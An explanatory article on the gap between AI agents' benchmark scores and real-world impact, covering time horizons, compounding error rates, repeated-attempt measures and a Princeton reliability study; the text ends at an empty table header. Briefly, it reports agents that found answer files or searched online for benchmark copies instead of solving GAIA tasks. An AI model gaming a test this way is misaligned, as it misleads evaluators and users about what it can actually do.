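# Why AI agents' benchmark gains may not translate into real-world use

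## The gap between test scores and use, and the argument that explains it

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. If a user asks about a crashing program, a chatbot replies with text, while an agent opens the files, changes a line, runs the program, reads the new error and repeats these steps until it stops. Companies offer agents that write code, make purchases, send emails and deal with customers.

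During 2025 and 2026, agents went from failing nearly all the tasks in some very hard tests to passing nearly all of them. The measurable effects on firms' output, jobs and the pace of research have been smaller and later than the scores led many people to expect. One common explanation is that agents fail too unpredictably to be left unsupervised, checking their work takes up much of the time they save, and organisations change slowly. This explanation is plausible, but it combines several claims that can be true or false separately.

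### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

An agent is built around a model, a trained network that takes in text or images and produces text. A model cannot open a file by itself. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. In each pass of the loop, the scaffold sends the model a description of the situation, carries out the action the model picks and returns the result.

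Scaffolds greatly affect test scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings that helped its GPT-5.6 Sol model on a set of puzzle games where it had done surprisingly badly. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available from move to move, and the other, "compaction", condensed long histories. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official scaffold.

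A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, has a simple scoring rule. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the procedure. The model may reason and run Python code within a limit of one million tokens (fragments of words), and then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. It gets one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one, however good its reasoning.

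A benchmark score describes capability, meaning what an agent can do on average or at its best. It provides much less information about reliability, which is how consistently, robustly and predictably the agent performs, and how bad its failures are. For example, an agent that always solves the same four-fifths of the tasks and an agent that fails at random one time in five can both score 80%. A user can learn which jobs to give the first agent, but has to check every job the second one does.

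Some evaluators prefer a unit that is easier to relate to work. The evaluation group METR uses the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when an agent can complete tasks of that length at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

### How fast the scores rose

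The puzzle games on which OpenAI changed its settings make up ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them solved completely on first sight.

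The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines a score that is harsher than a count of completed levels. An agent that completes a level in *a* actions, where a strong human tester needed *h*, scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, with a cap slightly above human efficiency. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the human therefore scores 1%, and one that finishes every level of every game in twice the human number of actions would score only 25% overall. Later levels carry more weight, so the first level of a five-level game contributes one-fifteenth of that game's total.

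At release, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. That is less than a tenth of what an agent would earn by clearing only the introductory level of each game at human speed. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The March and September figures come from similar test setups. In March the foundation gave models a short general prompt, no tools, and their own previous reply at each turn. Its "Standard" scaffold in September is also minimal and is the same for every company's model, with the model selecting which notes to carry forward. Astra scored 99.9% with a different scaffold that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that OpenAI had based its claims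 about artificial general intelligence (AGI) on that higher score. The right figure for measuring progress since March is 62.7%, but 99.9% is arguably more useful to a customer who wants to know what Astra can do, since the customer can also turn on the memory features.

Cost slightly complicates these results. The 62.7% run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they completed. The 99.9% run cost less, about $19,000. In another run, with OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

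FrontierMath scores show a similar climb over a longer period. A single problem in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, can take a specialist days. When Epoch announced the tier in July 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.25%, or three of the 48 problems Epoch kept private. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction-market page from the same day, records the 6.25% score. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems in the current version; OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%.

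The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported on 12 September in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra had also solved the last problem still unsolved by any AI, and that Epoch now called the tier saturated. LLM Reference, a site that republishes Epoch's data, lists a newer result of 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol, from a run that began on 29 September.

This comparison is less exact than the one for ARC-AGI-3. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 more. Excluding all 19 from the launch test would raise o4-mini's score only to about 10%, so these changes explain little of the rise. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that Epoch also raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025, and it is unclear how much that increased scores.

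A more specific worry is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions. If that access had helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on those 28 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of them, compared with 55% of the problems that Epoch held back. The samples are small, but the results suggest that leakage didn't raise the model's score.

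A score near 100% also means that a test can no longer measure much improvement. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. The systems had to prove or disprove them in the proof-checking language Lean. One system, Astra, settled two conjectures, a score of 3%. That is impressive for a machine, but the score is still low enough for the test to measure further improvement.

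### From a score to an effect

About 22% of US firms used AI in July 2026, according to the Census Bureau's survey. This figure can't be compared directly with test scores, because it measures the share of firms that use AI rather than the work AI does, and a firm can use AI without giving it anything important to do. Still, someone who knew only the test scores would probably guess that more firms used it.

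The argument about what lies in between runs as a chain:

test score → acceptable work → dependable work → permission to act unchecked → adoption by firms → measured output and research progress

Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle refunds. The agent has a high score on a customer-service benchmark, which means that it did well with simulated customers. The retailer's manager may still be unhappy with its replies to real customers, because the manager also cares about tone, company policy and other things that no scoring rule covers. Even if the replies are good at first, the manager needs them to stay good over thousands of requests, including when a customer phrases things oddly or the payment system times out. At a thousand requests a day, an agent that is right 99% of the time makes ten mistakes a day, while one that is right 99.99% of the time makes one every ten days.

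The manager must next decide whether the agent can issue refunds alone (automation) or only after a person reviews them (augmentation). Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability* that augmentation tools get a reliability "discount" because a person reviews their work, whereas an unattended agent that deals with customers gets none. Even if the manager lets the agent issue refunds alone, other retailers still have to buy it, connect it to their own systems and reorganize their staff. The saving then appears in output statistics only if the freed hours go into something the statistics count. Similarly, faster coding speeds up a laboratory's research only to the extent that coding was holding it back.

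The chain is a simplification, because a weak link lowers the total effect without necessarily bringing it to zero. A firm can skip the permission step and still gain from an agent that is often wrong, if checking the agent's work costs less than doing the work. An AI company can also use agents in its own research within weeks, long before the average firm has bought any.

### Three claims that predict the same gap

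People who say that benchmark gains do not translate into use may mean that benchmarks measure the wrong thing, that agents are able but not dependable, or that even dependable tools diffuse slowly. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and households, including the changes they make to use it. All three explanations predict high scores alongside small effects, so the gap alone is not enough to tell which is right, and it is easy to present evidence for one as though it supported the others.

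In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note that designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI systems instead of people, that they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to the test. There is decent evidence of training to the test. The older ARC tests encode colours as numbers, and when the ARC Prize Foundation checked Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the correct number-to-colour mapping even though the prompt mentioned neither the mapping nor the test. The foundation took this as a strong sign that the model's training had included plenty of ARC data.

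ARC Prize deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones, which makes memorisation a weaker explanation of the recent scores. ARC Prize itself raises the remaining objection, that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and much of the real world has neither.

If the measurement complaint is wrong, agents' scores on real jobs, graded by the people who normally do those jobs, should rise about as fast as their benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues tried something similar with recurring tasks from their own workplace, Epoch. The best agents met 65% of the rubric, and all the outputs would have needed rejection or revision if a colleague had submitted them. But Epoch had to drop one task, basic chart-making, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. One task is weak evidence of a trend,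 but it shows that the gap can close for one type of work while staying open for the rest.

According to the dependability argument, average performance is the wrong thing to rely on, even though benchmarks may measure it quite well. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 14 models, running each task five times with reworded instructions and adding faults to the tools. Over 18 months of model releases, accuracy improved substantially, but reliability improved only modestly.

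They acknowledge that their argument could fail if accuracy gets high enough, because the pattern of the remaining failures may then stop mattering. For high-stakes unattended work, they put that point at 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. They also concede that a straight-line projection of their own reliability trend reaches 100% in three years. They reject the projection because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before. Much of their case depends on that expectation, which is a judgement rather than a measurement.

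It would be evidence against the dependability claim if agents gave the same result on repeated attempts and their stated confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. Firms could provide more direct evidence against it by removing human review from important work and seeing no rise in costly mistakes.

Slow diffusion would hold effects back even if both of these problems went away. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and diffusion, which starts with early adoption and later involves adaptation. A language model is an invention, and an AI code editor is a product. The claim about slow diffusion would look strong if firms left proven tools unused, but weak if a dependable agent spread through an ordinary industry within a year or so and raised output there without much reorganisation.

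Slow diffusion and poor reliability would limit the economic effects of AI agents differently. Suppose AI companies released no new models after today. If slow diffusion is the main obstacle, economic effects should keep growing for years as firms adopt existing models. If poor reliability is the main obstacle, those effects should level off at whatever firms can gain from agents under human review. Saying only that "benchmarks don't translate" obscures this difference.

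### Who holds which view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who have developed the sceptical case most fully, expect unreliability and slow adoption to keep AI's economic effects gradual. In a September 2026 essay, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked where the predicted "intelligence explosion" was and interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. That same month, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, disputed the claim that Astra is AGI.

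The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group around Daniel Kokotajlo, takes the opposing view. It expects AI to automate AI research, which requires only a few laboratories to adopt agents, not the whole economy. Anthropic's leadership holds a similar view. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry".

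## Why small error rates matter more as tasks get longer

An agent has more chances to go wrong on a longer task. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task, the agent completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps would finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time, while one that succeeds at 99.9% would finish it 90% of the time. Someone who watched only a few steps would struggle to tell the two agents apart.

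People usually cite this formula as bad news for agents. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned it around by asking how long a task can get before the success rate drops to some level *s*. Solving *p*ⁿ = *s* gives:

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, while one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A benchmark of short tasks would show a gain of less than one percentage point, which looks like stagnation, even though the agent can finish tasks ten times as long. Compounding therefore explains why high scores on short tasks haven't produced agents that people can leave alone with long ones, but it also implies that the gap could close quickly.

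Sinha and colleagues then tested models on a long but very easy task. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

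The models did worse than the formula predicts because their accuracy declined as they went along. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals the record contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Making the models larger didn't remove this effect, but letting them reason before answering did. GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go, compared with 432 for the next-best model, Claude 4 Sonnet.

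### A half-life for agents

Real tasks rarely divide into countable steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used time instead. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need for the work. The chance of success is then

success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

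where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's half-life, which is the same thing as its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. This answers a question that time horizons otherwise leave open, which is why an agent that can do a day's work can't just do it twice.

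Under this model, agents are highly reliable only on very short tasks. An agent with a half-life of 16 hours succeeds on 80% of 5.2-hour tasks, 99% of 14-minute tasks, and 99.9% of 83-second tasks.

Ord found that his curve fit METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he didn't run a formal comparison. Under the half-life model, every agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, which can be checked against METR's later figures.

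| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | about 4 h | at most 0.25 |

The first pair comes from Ord's paper and the second from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from a METR (2026) post about its modelling assumptions. The 80% figure for Mythos Preview is rounded and comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. All four ratios are below 0.32, two of them far below. Taken at face value, these ratios mean that the agents fail on fairly short tasks much more often than they would if their success rate followed a half-life.

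### How METR gets its 80% figures

The face value may be misleading, because METR doesn't find an 80% horizon by looking for tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has each agent attempt every task several times, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is again the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR reads the 80% horizon off the curve at *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

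This curve leaves almost no room for failure on very short tasks, but agents sometimes fail them. The fitting procedure then flattens the whole curve to fit those failures, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR demonstrated this by pretending that Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical agent was strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours, and the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from 0.10 to at least 0.22.

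The human timings are also noisy. METR estimates that four in five fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. A rough correction for this noise gives Opus 4.6 horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. Until March 2026, METR's procedure also contained a mistake that made every curve slightly too flat, and The Decoder's December 2025 figures for Opus 4.5 predate the fix. The true ratios are therefore probably closer to Ord's prediction than those in the table, although none of these corrections raises the ratio to 0.32.

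### Does the risk fall as the agent goes on?

Another explanation for the low ratios is that Ord was wrong about constant risk. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis, which studies how long things last before they fail. It can be written as

success = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's half-life, but if κ is below 1, the risk of failure in the next minute (the hazard) falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for humans. That convinced Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably don't have a constant half-life.

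Compared with Ord's original half-life model, setting κ to 0.6 raises the predicted success rate on long tasks and lowers it on short ones. On tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, an agent would succeed 35% of the time rather than 25%. On tasks a tenth as long as its horizon, it would succeed 84% of the time rather than 93%, so someone who hands over small jobs without supervision would see more failures than Ord's model predicts.

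Some similar evidence comes from outside METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the half-life were constant, doubling the task length should have cut 46% to about 21%. But the two groups may contain different kinds of work, which could matter a great deal because the agents' success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

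The hazard might fall because agents notice their mistakes and fix them. This possibility also weakens the *p*ⁿ argument, which assumes that every error is fatal. A coding agent that runs its program and sees an error message can try again. If it catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, a 1% error rate per step has the effect of a 0.1% error rate, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. How much this helps depends on the task, because some mistakes are hard to notice or undo. A wrong figure in a report usually doesn't trigger an error message, and an agent can't unsend an email.

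But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same falling hazard, as Ord pointed out in a footnote to his first paper, so the pattern doesn't prove that agents repair their mistakes. If the risk per minute is constant within each task but much higher in some tasks, agents will tend to fail the hard tasks early. The long successes will then come mostly from easy tasks, and the average risk will appear to fall even if agents never recover from a mistake.

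METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* contains at least one sign of such a mixture. On tasks close to its 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of similar length therefore differ a lot in difficulty for an agent, so at least part of the falling hazard could be an artefact.

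### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

Much unsupervised work needs a success rate of 99% or higher, and the choice of curve makes a large difference at that level. The results below are for Opus 4.6. The half-life curve passes through the model's 50% horizon, and the other two curves pass through both its 50% and 80% horizons.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 3 h 51 min | 10 min |
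| METR's logistic | 1 h 10 min | 19 seconds |
| Weibull | 1 h 10 min | 7 seconds |

The last two curves agree exactly at 50% and 80% but differ by a factor of more than two at 99%. When Ord compared the two curves as Hamilton had fitted them, they differed by a factor of 20 at 99%. The data don't settle which curve is right, because Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven. The figures in seconds are estimates rather than measurements, and a few stray failures on trivial tasks can change the slope used to calculate them.

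METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be so short that designing them and timing people on them would be hard. Faulty tasks would also distort the result, because if one task in a hundred is broken, even a perfect agent scores only 99%. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January.

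### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated attempts at a single task raise a related problem. Evaluators use two measures with confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, then over five attempts:

- pass@5 = 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%
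- pass^5 = 0.8⁵ = 33%

Both numbers describe the same agent. Pass@5 is the relevant measure for a programmer who can generate five versions of a fix and keep whichever works, while pass^5 is relevant for a retailer whose agent must handle the same kind of refund correctly five times in a row.

Attempts usually aren't independent, as GPT-5's results show. If GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and solved each of the rest half the time, its average success rate would be 50%. Independent attempts at that rate would give it a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and a 3% chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5). The actual values would be 66% and 34%. Retrying therefore helps this agent less than it would if attempts were independent, but the agent is also more consistent.

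Companies have begun to report how often a model is correct on every one of several attempts, which is a stricter measure than accuracy on a single attempt. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis correctly on all five attempts. That result would require about 91% accuracy on a single attempt if every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, but only 62.5% if the model always got the same questions right. Readers would need the results of the individual runs to tell these cases apart.

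### Retries need a good checker

Pass@k is useful only if something can pick out the successful attempt. With a perfect checker, an agent can keep trying until it succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its chance of success within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so an agent that succeeds on 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding within ten. Lean comes close to a perfect checker for mathematical proofs written in it, because it rejects invalid ones.

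Most checkers let some wrong answers through. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, and the agent retries until the checker accepts something. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

and the number of attempts allowed doesn't appear in the formula. With *p* at 80% and *f* at 10%, the result is 97.6%, however many retries the agent gets. A weaker agent that is right 20% of the time ends up at 71%, which is below what the stronger agent achieves on its first attempt with no checker at all. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made this argument in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), against the hope that cheap models could match expensive ones through repeated sampling.

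The formula treats all tasks as equally hard, and the cap gets worse when they aren't. On a task the agent can never solve, each retry is another chance for a wrong answer to pass the checker. With the same checker, the chance that a wrong answer has passed is 10% after one attempt and 41% after five.

### How quickly the nines arrive

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving software, calls the slow improvement in reliability from 90% to 99% to 99.9% a "march of nines". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that each additional nine takes about the same amount of work, and that Tesla added two or three in his roughly five years there.

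The effect of small error rates on long tasks is compatible with the exponential trend in agents' time horizons. Under the half-life model, each extra nine of reliability beyond 99%, such as from 99% to 99.9%, divides the time horizon by ten. Offsetting that takes a tenfold increase in the horizon, or about 3.3 doublings. If horizons double at a steady pace, agents also gain nines at a steady pace for tasks of a given length, though there is disagreement about how long each nine takes.

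*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. At the seven-month pace, each additional nine of reliability takes nearly two years, close to Karpathy's experience at Tesla. METR released new measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, at which pace each nine takes about a year.

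The shape of the curve also affects how long the 99% horizon takes to reach the length that the 50% horizon has already reached. Under a constant half-life, it takes about six doublings, or 22 months at the recent pace. If κ is 0.6, it takes about ten doublings, or three years. If the trend continues, unreliability on tasks like METR's would delay unsupervised use by a few years in either case, rather than prevent it.

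The trend has become hard to measure. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were 8 hours or longer, and none was longer than 30 hours. When an agent solves most of the longest tasks, the results give little evidence of where its limit lies. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Dropping the tasks METR had made public lowered the central estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of machine-learning problems on which the model did especially well.

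Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR's own title for the update, however, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

Horizons also vary widely with the type of work. METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. It also reports that on one set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed.

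Naam argues that the difference is just as large inside AI companies. From company data, he estimates 80% horizons for real work of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap between these figures and METR's comes from how METR times people. Its testers start with little background, and Naam notes that a specialist might do the same task up to ten times faster. That would account for much of the difference from METR's 4-hour figure for Mythos Preview. It wouldn't explain why, as Naam also found, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from METR's trend. If he is right, agents will take longer to reach each additional nine of reliability in real work than on METR's tasks.

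## What repeated testing shows about agent reliability

Time horizons and benchmark scores can't show whether an agent that handled a refund correctly on Monday would handle the same refund correctly on Tuesday, or notice if it got it wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the repeated tests behind the dependability argument. The Princeton group released a preprint in February 2026. The final version, from the International Conference on Machine Learning, covers newer models and fixes two faults in the preprint, so its numbers replace the preprint's.

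### Where the four dimensions come from

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues concluded that nobody can yet calculate that probability for agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, which makes it unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance all the requests and web pages an agent will encounter, and the software around it keeps changing.

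Instead, they looked for concerns that recur in the safety standards of industries where failures can kill people. *Consistency* came from the requirements that flight software behave the same way every time and that a reactor's safety systems trigger within tight time limits. *Robustness* came from car makers, who have to consider situations in which a sensor gives misleading readings even though every part works as designed. *Predictability* came from nuclear engineers, who model how a plant can fail and how likely each failure is. *Safety*, in the narrow sense of limits on the harm a failure does, came from aviation regulators, who aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours and set looser limits for minor ones.

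Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), addressed to the US standards agency, calls this agreement between industries strong evidence that the four dimensions are fundamental. The agreement is a good reason to measure all four, but it doesn't show that any particular formula measures them well. Most of the disputable choices are about how to measure them.

### The twelve measures

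| Dimension | Measure | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | The agent uses the same kinds of action in each run |
| | Action order | The agent takes its actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Time and cost vary little between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats or tool interfaces change |
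| | Prompts | Accuracy holds up when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Confidence is higher on tasks the agent got right |
| | Brier score | Confidence is near 100% on successes and near 0% on failures |
| Safety | Compliance | The agent rarely breaks a rule |
| | Harm severity | The violations that do occur are minor |

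Every score runs from 0 to 1. To get outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times, take the share of runs that succeed, *p*, and average this quantity over all tasks:

(2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in 4 out of 5 runs gets a consistency score of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 on that task. Five successes give a score of 1, and three give 0.04. Five failures also give a score of 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

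Each robustness score is a ratio, capped at 1:

robustness = accuracy under the disturbance / normal accuracy

If rewording the instructions cuts an agent's accuracy from 80% to 60%, it scores 0.75.

For predictability, the researchers ask the agent, once it has finished, how confident it is that its work is correct. They then sort the tasks into groups by stated confidence and calculate

calibration = 1 − Σ (*n*/*N*) × |*a* − *c*|

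where *n* is the number of tasks in a group, *N* is the total number of tasks, *a* is the group's success rate and *c* is its average confidence. For discrimination, they pair every success with every failure and count how often the agent was more confident about the success. Random confidence scores would give about 0.5.

Suppose two agents each get 70% of tasks right. One reports 70% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help a manager decide which results to check. The other reports 95% on every task it got right and 30% on every task it got wrong. Its calibration is only 0.875, but its discrimination is perfect, so the manager could accept the confident results and check the rest. The Brier score combines the two qualities:

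Brier score = 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

Here *c* is the agent's confidence on a single task, and *y* is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The agent that always reports 70% scores 0.79, and the other scores 0.97.

The safety score depends on how often an agent breaks a rule and how much each violation matters:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

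Each task in which the agent breaks a rule gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, based on its worst violation. An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 1 − (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95.

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It uses only the Brier score to measure predictability. The researchers leave safety out because an average could hide catastrophic harm from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

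### How the researchers ran the tests

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). They ran each agent on two benchmarks. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that may require several steps of web browsing, calculation or reading files, and the researchers used 165 of them. The agent's short answer has to match the official one. τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") simulates customer service, in this case for an airline. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database, and succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

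The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the test, some of the official solutions involved cancelling flights that the agent was not allowed to cancel under the airline's policy.

Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, they changed data formats or injected faults such as time-outs and server errors at a rate of 20%. GPT-4o also read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

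### What changed after the preprint

The preprint's formula for outcome consistency contained a mistake. It compared the variation between runs with the largest variation possible at that success rate, but it overestimated the first by 25% when there were five runs. Any task with mixed results therefore got a negative score, which the researchers' code rounded up to zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. Four readers noticed the problem, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard.

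In their post on the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. The dashboard's combined scores for the two benchmarks now range from 0.55 to 0.87, partly because the formula changed and partly because the models and test setup did. The old formula had a clear meaning, the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The new one is more informative but more lenient. With only five runs, an agent that succeeded or failed at random would score about 0.2 on average, not 0.

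The other fault was that agents could find GAIA's answers. The folder with each task's input also held a file with the answer. File paths included the benchmark's name, so agents could tell they were taking a known test, and many went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the Princeton group had already caught agents searching for a benchmark online instead of solving the task. For the final version, the researchers removed the answers and the name, and blocked the common copies. They also added a missing software component, without which agents had failed every task involving an Excel file.

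### What the final results show

All the newly added models were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. GPT-5.5's overall reliability was 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Most of the difference comes from consistency, which was 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an agent has fewer ways to go wrong on τ-bench because it can choose from only a limited set of actions, while an agent on the open web can take many different routes.

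The table shows six of the 15 agents' GAIA scores, from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that test.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to rewording | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
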